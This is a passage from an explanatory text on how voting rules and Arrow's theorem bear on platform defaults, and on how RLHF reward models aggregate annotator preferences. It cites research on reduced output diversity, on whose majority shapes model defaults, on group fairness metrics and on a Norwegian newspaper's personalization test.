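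Like plurality, the random ballot ignores second choices, so more than a third of draws produce a clip that most users rank last. If the app makes a new draw at every visit, each group gets its share of the screen over time, but if it keeps a single draw for a year, everybody gets one person's choice for that whole year.

The *maximin rule* picks the option whose worst-off person does best. Friends who settle on a film that nobody hates are following this rule, and designers of group recommendation software call it "least misery". On rankings alone, the three clips tie under this rule because each is somebody's last choice.

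Suppose users also score the clips from 0 to 10, and that a score means the same thing whoever gives it. The lowest score is 1 for A, 2 for B, and 4 for C, because the 51 users who rank C last find it dull but harmless. C has the highest minimum, so maximin picks it, even though it lost both its head-to-head votes. If one of those 51 users found C distressing and gave it a 0, maximin would switch to B. The rule strongly protects against a default that is terrible for someone, but it lets one person's score outweigh those of 99 others. That is easier to accept for a public notice about an emergency than for an entertainment feed.

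### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem about whether any rule could escape such problems. It concerns rules that turn people's rankings into a collective ranking, which is what a feed needs when it shows the same order to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
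- Social ordering: the result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

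Arrow proved that with three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all five.

Head-to-head voting does not always produce a social ordering. If two of the 26 users who rank B, A, C move C above A, then A still beats B by 51 to 49 and B still beats C by 62 to 38, but C now beats A by 51 to 49. Whichever clip the app puts at the top, a majority prefers another, a result known as Condorcet's paradox.

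Plurality and Borda always produce a ranking, but they violate independence. Suppose the 11 users who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. Nobody has changed their preference between A and B, yet A gains 11 points in the Borda count and overtakes B by 113 to 111. Plurality also violates weak Pareto, because two clips that are nobody's first choice tie at zero even if everyone prefers one of them to the other.

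Near-copies of popular clips cause a related problem on any platform where people upload them. Suppose someone uploads a copy of C, and half of C's 38 supporters prefer the copy. C drops to 19 first places, and B wins under plurality with 37. Under Borda, a copy can help the original, because each clip earns a point for every clip ranked below it. If every user ranks a slightly worse copy of A just below A, A gains a point from every user and wins by 202 points to B's 160. Head-to-head votes between the original clips would not change in either case. Strictly speaking, Arrow's independence condition is about changes in people's rankings, and here the list of options changes. Arrow's own example, a candidate who dies after the vote, has been criticized as confusing the two.

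The Borda count is also open to manipulation. If 10 of the 25 users who rank A first falsely put B last, B drops to 101 points and A wins with 102. If all 25 do so, C, their least preferred option, wins with 112. Borda is said to have replied that his scheme was meant for honest people, but a platform with fake accounts can't assume honesty. With three or more options, no reasonable rule can prevent strategic voting for every possible set of preferences unless it involves chance, as the random ballot does. But Goodin and List note that plurality limits the temptation. Under plurality, a user does best to back whichever of the two likely winners they prefer.

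There is still a good argument for giving up independence. A user who ranks C between B and A may well prefer B to A more strongly than a user who ranks B directly above A. Borda uses C's position as a rough clue to how strong that preference is. The clue is more useful in a short list of quite different clips chosen by editors than in an open catalogue full of copies.

### What Arrow's theorem leaves open

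Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions for every possible set of rankings. Some rules can still be much better than others, and several rules can agree in a particular case. If 60 of the 100 users ranked A first and the other 40 ranked it second, plurality, Borda and head-to-head voting would all choose A. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Applying similar reasoning to defaults, a company might argue that every way of combining preferences is arbitrary, so it may as well use the simplest count, but this does not follow from the theorem.

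Some disagreements are easier to settle by vote than others. Suppose a chatbot's developer has to choose a short, medium or long default answer, and each user likes a length less the further it is from their favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences *single-peaked*. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences, head-to-head votes always give a consistent ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are lined up by favourite length. The 100 users in the example don't have single-peaked preferences, because each clip is somebody's last choice, and with single-peaked preferences nobody ranks the middle option last. They still have a Condorcet winner, so single-peaked preferences are sufficient for one but not necessary.

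Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, explains why impossibility results are so common and why they are no reason for despair. Each added condition eliminates some rules. To single out one rule, a theorist has to add conditions until only that rule is left, and one more condition may then eliminate it too. Any argument that identifies a unique rule, as May's does, is therefore close to an impossibility result. Such an argument should be judged by whether its conditions are reasonable for the decision at hand.

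Arrow himself called the conditions value judgments. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) reject as naive the idea that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input to language models untenable, and they point out that which properties are worth having depends heavily on context. A company that has to give up one of the five conditions can explain which one and why. Independence deserves more weight for an open video catalogue than for a list of three answer lengths.

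### What rankings leave out

The 26 users who rank C, A, B would give the same ranking whether they love C and barely tolerate A or like the two almost equally. Rankings also don't show whether a user who gets their last choice is slightly bored or cannot follow the clip at all because it has no captions.

Arrow deliberately left such information out because he thought comparing the strength of different people's preferences had no meaning. Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't remove the impossibility if the measurements can't be compared between people. He also showed that allowing comparisons between people does remove it, even if they establish only who would be better off than whom and not by how much.

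Rules differ in how much of this information they need. A utilitarian rule picks the option with the largest total benefit, which requires comparing one person's gain with another's loss. With two options, this amounts to a majority vote weighted in proportion to what each person has at stake. Maximin requires comparing how well off different people would be, but not the size of their gains. In median grading, people grade each option, for instance from "terrible" to "excellent", and the option with the highest middle grade wins.

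| Rule | What the system has to learn from each user | What it has to compare between users |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, random ballot | First choice | Nothing |
| Approval voting | Which options are acceptable | Nothing |
| Condorcet, Borda | A ranking, or choices between pairs | Nothing |
| Median grading | A grade for each option | What the grades mean |
| Largest total benefit | How much better one option is than another | Gains and losses |
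| Maximin | How well off each option would leave them | Who would be worse off |

Median grading meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, at least with an odd number of people. Arrow acknowledged late in life that grades allow possibilities his theorem had excluded. But grading avoids the theorem's limits only if people use the grades in the same way. If one user gives five stars to anything watchable and another saves them for masterpieces, their grades may carry no more information than their rankings.

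Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about people's well-being the most promising way around Arrow's result. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, is less hopeful and argues that even with full comparisons of people's well-being, workable rules have to ignore a range of questions about who gets what.

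Whether a company needs information about how one user's well-being compares with another's depends partly on whether setting a default is more like holding an election or judging what would be good for people. Sen regards voting as natural for elections and committees but unsuitable for judging a society's welfare, partly because votes don't directly provide such comparisons. The company's position is closer to a planner's than an election official's, because it infers what strangers should see from the videos users finish, and finishing a video is not a vote on that question.

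Comparisons of people's gains and losses don't have to be precise. In Sen's example, nobody needs an exact scale of happiness to see that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Similarly, a deaf user clearly loses more from a safety video without captions than a hearing user loses from a video with them. Reports of satisfaction can mislead, because people who have gone without something for a long time may stop expecting it. A user who has never had captions might give a poor service a good score. Sen therefore prefers to look at what people are able to do, which here would mean checking whether the user can follow the video.

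A company that has only rankings can still estimate how badly a choice might turn out. Dai and Fleisig describe a measure called *distortion*, which compares the benefit from a rule's winner with the benefit from the best option, in the worst case that fits the rankings. Suppose each of the 100 users has one unit of benefit to divide among the three clips, and never gives a clip more than one they rank higher. In the worst case for each clip, the best clip would provide about 4.1 times as much total benefit as B (the Borda winner), 4.9 times as much as C (the plurality winner) and 6.2 times as much as A (the Condorcet winner). B is therefore the safest choice by this measure. A is the riskiest because only 25 users rank it first, and the rest might get almost nothing from it. But the calculation assumes that every user has the same total benefit to divide, which is already a comparison between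 people. A user who can follow only one of the three clips may have far more at stake than someone who would enjoy any of them.

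## How majority preference enters a language model's default answer

A company that sorts a feed by popularity knows that it is counting preferences, but engineers who train a language model usually describe the counting as estimating quality. It happens before any user has asked a question, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the company trains the model to produce more of what they preferred. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF.

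### From many judgments to one score

RLHF starts with a model that has learned to write from a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and usually from example answers as well. The company then collects comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The dataset stores the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

Next, the company trains a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry formula connects scores to choices:

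P(an annotator prefers *y* to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 should win 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by 3, 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as well as possible, by minimizing the sum of ln(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score)) over all comparisons. This sum is large when losers score higher than winners.

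Finally, the company trains the language model to write answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting far from the model it started with. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons directly without a separate reward model, and in theory reaches the same result.

Disagreement disappears mainly in the second step. Suppose answer 1 wins 60 percent of its comparisons with answer 2. Every annotator may find the two nearly equal and lean slightly towards answer 1, or 60 percent may be certain that answer 1 is right and 40 percent just as certain that it is wrong. The fitted scores are the same in both cases, because the formula treats every split as the wavering of one typical judge. The company cannot recover the difference if it pooled the comparisons without recording who made them.

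Disagreement between annotators is often noise. In one widely used public dataset, annotators disagree with each other 37 percent of the time, and researchers attribute much of this to random error (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*). Averaging removes slips of attention, which does no harm, but it also removes differences that come from people's circumstances. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gets slightly better answers, but poorer students may not find out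 how they could afford college.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting scores in this way amounts to using a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces versions of the result to work on chess tournaments and gives a short proof.

Let B(*y*) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer *y* to a randomly drawn rival. This is the Borda count written as an average rather than a total. At the best fit, no small change to the score of *y* can improve the predictions. Setting the derivative to zero turns this into an equation:

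average over rivals *z* of 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*))) = B(*y*)

So the formula must correctly predict how often *y* wins overall, though it can be wrong about any particular rival. The predicted win rate is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

Suppose annotators rank three answers, A, B and C, in the same way as the 100 users in the last section ranked three video clips. The Borda averages are 0.51 for A, 0.555 for B and 0.435 for C, and the fitted scores are about 0.03, 0.15 and −0.17. B gets the highest score, although a majority of 51 percent prefers A to B. With these scores, the formula predicts that only 47 percent do.

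RLHF therefore follows the majority when there are two possible answers, but with more it favours compromises, as the Borda count does. That may be good for a question about a family quarrel, but critics of Borda have long complained that it rewards blandness.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, rivals drawn from a fixed pool, and a separate score for every answer that training can set freely. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and must score answers that no annotator has judged, so they rely on features that answers share, and changing one answer's score changes others. Even very weak guarantees can then fail. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, for some sets of annotators, a reward model that adds up fixed features can give the lower score, of two answers, to the one they all prefer. The Borda result is best read as a description of the method's goal.

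### Majority labels and near-copies

Many companies have several annotators judge the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict. This changes the voting rule, although to an engineer it looks like cleaning the data. A 51–49 split and a 95–5 split produce the same label, and the reward model learns to rank answers by how many other answers they beat in majority votes, which is called the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A replaces B as the model's preferred answer even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

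Near-copies can change a Borda result, and they are common here because the candidate answers are usually samples from a model that phrases its most frequent answer in many ways. Suppose the pool contains eleven versions of A instead of one, along with B and C, and that annotators have no preference among the eleven. Each version of A now wins an average of 50.2 percent of its comparisons, and B wins 50.1 percent. A has overtaken B because B, which narrowly loses to A, is now compared with A far more often and with the weak answer C less often. An answer can therefore rank higher because the model already tended to produce it.

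Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases together count about as much as one answer. Someone then has to decide when two answers are the same. "See a doctor" and "see a doctor if it gets worse" are close by most measures of text similarity, but the difference might matter to a patient.

### How 60 percent becomes 98 percent

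In the last step of RLHF the company sets what can be called the *tilt strength*, *k*, which determines how hard training pushes towards high scores and away from the starting model. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

(its probability in the starting model) × e^(*k* × its score)

Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2. The formula fits this when the gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the odds of answer 1 after training are e^(0.405*k*), or 1.5^*k*, to 1, where *k* is the tilt strength. At a tilt strength of 5, the model gives answer 1 about 88 percent of the time, and at 10, about 98 percent.

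| Annotators who prefer answer 1 | Outputs at *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a tilt strength of 1 reproduces the split among annotators, and anything higher exaggerates it. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use settings equivalent to between 10 and 100. At the upper end of that range, a 51–49 preference between two synonyms makes the model almost stop using the less popular one.

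The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives answer 1 10 percent of the time, a tilt strength of 5 raises that to 46 percent, so the answer most annotators prefer still appears less often than the other. A strength of 10 raises it to about 86 percent.

These figures describe the result of perfect training, which real training may not reach. Amplifying the majority preference can also be useful. If 60 percent of annotators spot the correct dose of a medicine and 40 percent make a mistake, a model that gives the correct dose 98 percent of the time is much better than one that gives the wrong dose 40 percent of the time. Slocum and colleagues accept that some overweighting of the majority helps when disagreement comes from error, and in their own tests a setting between the usual one and proportional representation worked best. But the same tilt strength typically applies to every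 prompt, so a question about how to grieve is tilted toward the majority as strongly as a question about a dose.

### What comparisons leave out

Like rankings, comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to anyone. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which the answer that wins more comparisons leaves users worse off on average. Suppose 70 percent of users gain one unit of benefit when a new answer replaces the old one, and the other 30 percent lose ten. The average effect is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, a loss of 2.3 units per person. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority pick the new answer 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never do. The new answer wins 0.7 × 0.73, or just over 51 percent of comparisons, so it gets the higher score. A loss a hundred times larger for the minority would barely change this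 result, because they already choose the old answer nearly every time.

In a simplified mathematical model, Aouad and colleagues also show that the usual method gives people more weight the more their choices vary. The people who care most therefore have the least influence per comparison, which is nearly the opposite of what a company trying to do the most good would want.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. They use distortion, the worst-case ratio from the last section between the best option's benefit and the chosen one's. They assume that each answer gives each user a benefit between 0 and 1, and that users choose by the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number *c*. The larger *c* is, the more reliably people pick what is better for them. If each user makes only one comparison, then every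 possible training method has a distortion of at least

(*c*/2) × (1 + e^−*c*) / (1 − e^−*c*)

even with an unlimited number of users. At *c* = 5, a user picks a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3 percent of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. For some population of users, then, no method can guarantee more than about 39 percent of the average benefit that was available.

When *c* is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice this minimum, even if the model can move freely away from its starting point. With the usual penalty for drifting from that point, the worst case can grow exponentially with *c*.

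These are worst cases, and an ordinary set of users may look nothing like them. Nika Haghtalab, one of the three researchers, also co-wrote a later reply with Oko, Ulichney and others. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". It analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme rewards can be, and focuses on the mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers the model would give before RLHF. This attributes part of the problem to how companies choose the answers to compare, which they can change.

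Majority labels can even help. Aouad and colleagues prove that if people's tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, the answer a majority prefers in any pair also has the higher average benefit. They built a training method on this result and tested it on simulated people modelled on real ones, whose tastes did not have to be symmetric. Its results differed from the population's average preferences in 8 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent for standard RLHF. But symmetry fails in the most worrying cases, such as the Pell Grant, where a small group has far more at stake than everyone else.

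Asking each annotator more questions might solve the problem, but adding more annotators would not. If each annotator makes only one comparison, a company can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is split evenly between people who feel strongly. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart, under fairly mild conditions.

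Comparisons lose information even when nobody disagrees. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat questions as the voters and a model's ways of answering as the candidates. In their example, one way of answering is never the best for any single question but has the highest total benefit across all of them, and Borda does not select it. They prove that this kind of loss can occur with any training method that uses only comparisons, even with unlimited and error-free data. A cautious habit such as double-checking is easily lost this way, because it makes most answers slightly worse and a few much better.

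### How much alike the answers are

If training amplifies majorities, models should give less varied answers than people would. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. The study covered more than 70 models and reports 25 in detail. To compare answers, the researchers used a program to turn each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, and measured how closely the vectors matched, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction.

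In 79 percent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

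Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, rechecked these results and found the effect smaller than it looked. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 seem extreme, though Jiang and colleagues present 0.11 only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to add variety. That share is still about two to three times as high, but much of the similarity comes simply from answering the same question.

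The finding about the weaver wasn't well supported either. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in answers from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90 percent of them and weaving in about 3 percent. In answers from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 81 percent. The answers were strongly concentrated on one idea, with many rare alternatives. This would be more informative if we knew how often people choose the river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online to write answers, but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

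The Community Alignment project includes a human comparison, though for values rather than creativity. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Of the three answers the researchers had prepared, two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. The fourth was the ordinary reply of a language model, Llama 3.3. The main analysis used two scales from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy.

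People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used another model to place the answers on the same scales. In English, nearly all the answers fell on the secular and individualist side. They matched the preferences of only 41 percent of people, counting a person as matched if they scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The prompts bring out these differences, so the figure would probably be higher for requests such as fixing a spreadsheet.

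The study also shows how narrow output can distort feedback. Annotators usually choose among at most four answers, and 60 to 80 percent of four-answer sets from one model contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing security values. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a loss might want to hear about the support of their faith. If all four answers are secular, an annotator with the same wish can only pick the best secular one, and the data will record a preference for it. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

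### Separating pretraining from feedback

These surveys of finished models cannot establish that human feedback caused the narrowing. A model might favour the river because annotators preferred it, which would raise its score in the tilt formula, or because the model learned from more than two thousand years of writing about the river of time, which would raise its starting probability. Jiang and colleagues leave the question open and mention shared training data and text written by other models as further possibilities.

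Testing the same model before and after each stage of training can separate the two. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, did this with Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 kinds of task. They followed both the "Think" version, which reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version, which answers directly.

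| Training stage | Change in Think | Change in Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from comparisons (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left, as a share of the pretrained model's | 38% | 34% |

The changes are percentages of the pretrained model's variety. Almost two thirds of that variety was gone by the end, so pretraining alone cannot explain the narrowness. But the largest loss came from imitating example answers, before the models learned from any comparisons. Think learned from answers by just two other models, and on a set of conversations about contested values it ended up with 78 percent less variety than the pretrained model.

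Learning from comparisons reduced variety much more in Instruct, which still had more variety left to lose at that point. A GPT model had judged some of the pairs, so the preferences were not only those of people. The final stage rewarded answers to tasks that a program can check, so it was not RLHF in the sense used here. Some of the loss was desirable. On a set of programming problems, most of the decline in variety came from the models making fewer kinds of mistakes, and only 38 percent came from a narrower range of correct solutions.

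Other experiments link training on comparisons to narrower output more directly. When Slocum and colleagues trained a small model with DPO and asked it for very short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name. Changing the training objective to weaken the tilt toward majority preference restored much of the variety but somewhat lowered quality. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the data they should match, and that further training on examples can correct either too little or too much variety.

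Learning from comparisons can turn a modest majority preference into a near-certain default, and in some models it measurably reduces variety. This stage contributes more to the sameness users see in some models than in others. For most commercial models, outsiders can't tell how much it contributes because the companies don't release intermediate versions.

### Whose majority it is

A fair objection is that no majority of users voted on a chatbot's default answers. The company chooses a small group of annotators, who often follow its written instructions, and it sets some answers by policy. On this view, the default is an editorial decision and has little to do with popularity.

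Zhang and colleagues point out that several widely used datasets come from unrepresentative groups of annotators. Often, only a few people judge each answer. Jiang and colleagues give three as an example from existing datasets, though they collected 25 judgments for each item in their own. If 60 percent of a population prefers answer 1, a majority of three randomly chosen people will still favour answer 2 about 35 percent of the time. With 25 people, this falls to about 15 percent. A reward model learns from many prompts, so some of these errors cancel out. But Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched average human ratings less well on answers that people disagreed about, and the choice of default matters most for those answers.

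Zhang and colleagues' survey is the best evidence for the objection. In each of the five countries, people's preferences clustered around the balanced answers, with many people on every side. If the models had followed the majority of the public, their answers should have been near the middle too. They were well to one side, so the defaults did not come from an accurate count of what most people in these countries prefer.

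The objection changes whose majority is at issue, but not the arithmetic. If 60 percent of 40 contractors prefer an answer, a tilt strength of 10 still turns it into 98 percent of outputs, which go to users who had no part in the choice. A small pool makes the default harder to defend, because the company can't say it gave users what most of them wanted unless it can show that the annotators resemble them on the question at hand. They probably do on spelling, but the Pell Grant example shows how they might not on advice about religion or money.

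Company policy can override annotators' majority preference. If a company forbids its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model should refuse even if every annotator finds an explanation more helpful. Companies have also replaced some human judgments with judgments based on written principles. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a list of principles called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to the choice of principles, because someone has to combine different people's views about which ones to include, and someone or something has to decide what happens when two conflict. Outsiders can at least read a published list and object to it, whereas even the company would have to test a reward model to find out whose preferences prevailed.

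## Measuring who is served worse by a popular default

A popular default can serve a small group badly while the average score across all users stays high. To detect this, a company has to choose which groups of users to compare and how to measure how well the default serves each one. It also has to compare the default with a real alternative, because a group's low score means less if every other available default would score just as low for that group. The company should report each group's result next to the average.

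### What to measure

*Mean satisfaction* is the average, over all users, of a score for how happy they are with what they see. *Worst-group satisfaction* is the average score in the least satisfied group. The *opt-out rate* is the share of users who leave the default when they can, for example by turning personalization back on. The *match to a user's usual mix* is how closely what the default shows resembles what the person normally chooses. If 30 percent of the films someone has watched are little known and the default shows only hits, the match is poor.

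Suppose a service has 1,000 users and scores their satisfaction from 0 to 1. Default P, a list of the most popular items, scores 0.9 with 800 users and 0.3 with the other 200. Default Q, a more varied list, scores 0.75 and 0.7 with the same two groups. The mean for P is (800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.3) / 1,000, or 0.78, and the mean for Q is 0.74.

| Measure | P | Q | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction, each user counted equally | 0.78 | 0.74 | P |
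| Mean satisfaction, each group counted equally | 0.60 | 0.725 | Q |
| Worst-group satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.70 | Q |
| Opt-out rate, if people leave below 0.5 | 20% | 0% | Q |
| Opt-out rate, if people leave below 0.8 | 20% | 100% | P |

P has the higher mean because the gain of 0.15 each for 800 people outweighs the loss of 0.4 each for 200. If the smaller group made up more than about 27 percent of users, Q would have the higher mean. Q scores higher on worst-group satisfaction, which applies the maximin rule to groups, however small the smaller group is. Choosing between these measures is a value choice about how much small gains for many people count against large losses for a few.

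Measuring how closely P and Q match users' usual mix leads to the same disagreement. Suppose hits make up 80 percent of what the larger group usually watches and 30 percent of what the smaller group watches, while P shows 90 percent hits and Q shows 60 percent. P is off by 10 points for the larger group and 60 for the smaller, and Q is off by 20 and 30. P has the smaller average error (20 points against 22), but Q has the smaller error for the smaller group, which both match worse.

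*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of research on serving people with different values, concludes that no way of averaging is right for every purpose and recommends interpreting overall and group results together. *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (2019) defines a system as unfair if its lists match some groups' tastes worse than others', and Klimashevskaia, in *Popularity Bias as Ethical and Technical Issue in Recommendation*, describes fairness as equal accuracy across groups. Both definitions compare groups, but the gap between groups is less useful on its own. A default that gave all 1,000 users a satisfaction of 0.3 would have no gap, yet nobody would be better off than under P.

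The opt-out rate has the advantage of recording what people do. But it misses people who don't know about the switch or who stay because the alternative is no better. It also can't be used to judge how well the default serves teenagers who aren't legally allowed to opt out.

The choice of groups can hide a problem. If the company compared users under 30 with older users, and the 200 dissatisfied people were spread evenly between them, both age groups would score 0.78 under P. Comparing many small groups can make a problem appear where none exists. Suppose 70 percent of users are satisfied in each of 20 groups, and the company asks 25 people from each. By chance alone, the lowest group's result will typically be about 53 percent. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want researchers to report the size of each group and the uncertainty in its result.

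### A field test at a Norwegian newspaper

Companies rarely publish experiments that compare a popularity-based default with a real alternative. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports one from Aftenposten, Norway's largest national newspaper. Editors there place the first four front-page articles by hand, along with three or four further down, and choose the pool of articles from which software fills the remaining positions.

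Before the test, the software ranked the pool the same way for everyone. Popularity, meaning recent clicks, made up 50 percent of an article's score. Another 25 percent depended on how new it was and on a news value that journalists had given it. The last 25 percent came from its click-through rate, the share of front-page displays that led to a click.

From 30 November 2023 to 2 January 2024, the newspaper randomly divided about 58,000 subscribers who read it on their phones into two equal groups. One group kept the old ranking. For the other, a prediction of each reader's interests made up 20 percent of the score, and the other three parts fell to 40, 20 and 20 percent. The software predicted these interests from subscribers' clicks over the previous 21 days.

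| Result | Old ranking | 20% personalized |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 52.4% | 60.1% |
| Articles displayed per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Different articles displayed per day, all readers | 142 | 245 |
| Different articles clicked per day, all readers | 128 | 229 |
| Share of clicks on popular articles | 87.6% | 84.0% |

The click-through rate rose by almost 15 percent, mostly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. They clicked only about 1 percent more often. After clicking, they spent 105 seconds on an article, up from 103, and still read about half of it. Personalization seems to have saved readers some searching without making them read much more.

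Variety increased, but more across the readership than for any one reader. When different readers see different articles, the total number of articles shown rises even if each reader's selection is no broader. Displays were also spread slightly more evenly across sections such as world news, culture and sport. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.650 to 0.615 for displays and from 0.552 to 0.542 for clicks.

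The size of the effect on popularity bias depends on the measure. The average number of daily views per displayed article fell by 49 percent, mostly because somewhat fewer views were spread across many more articles. The share of clicks that went to popular articles, which is a better guide to what people read, fell by less than four percentage points.

Holzleitner and colleagues also compared readers by how active they were. Under the old popularity ranking, the least active readers clicked 61 percent of the articles they saw on an average day, and the most active clicked 45 percent. Occasional readers may have been served better because they came mainly for the day's big stories. With personalization, the figures rose to 67 and 54 percent. All activity groups clicked a larger share, so on this measure personalization improved results both on average and for the worst-off group.

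The test has several limits. Only half of the old ranking's score came from popularity, and editors had chosen the pool of articles. The new ranking still gave popularity twice the weight of personal interest. The experiment therefore shows what a modest amount of personalization adds to a mixture of popularity and editorial judgment. It covered only established subscribers on phones, for 34 days that included Christmas, and the analysis left out articles that nobody clicked. The researchers did not ask readers whether they were satisfied or measure cancellations. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, the newspaper's owner, which kept the personalized ranking after the test.

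Earlier tests that Holzleitner and colleagues review had similar results. In 2007, partly personalized recommendations on Google News had a click-through rate 38 percent higher than a list of recently popular articles, although the popular list occasionally did better when there was celebrity news. At Forbes.com, the best of 20 methods raised the click-through rate from about 1 to 1.4 percent, but the researchers found popularity hard to beat. A later improvement at Google News increased clicks on recommendations but not on the home page as a whole, so it apparently drew readers away from other parts of the page.

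### People with less popular tastes

Aftenposten's test grouped readers by how much they read, so it can't show whether people with unusual interests were worse off. Most studies of that question use existing collections of ratings. Many follow the approach of *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues, 2019), which used a million ratings that 6,040 people gave to about 3,900 films. It called the most-rated fifth of the films popular, then sorted users by what share of the films they had rated were popular. The bottom fifth of users were "niche", the top fifth were "blockbuster-focused", and the rest were "diverse".

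Each recommender gave users a list of ten films. The researchers measured a film's popularity as the share of all users who had rated it, and compared the average popularity of a group's recommendations, *R*, with that of the films the group had already rated, *H*:

change in popularity = (*R* − *H*) / *H*

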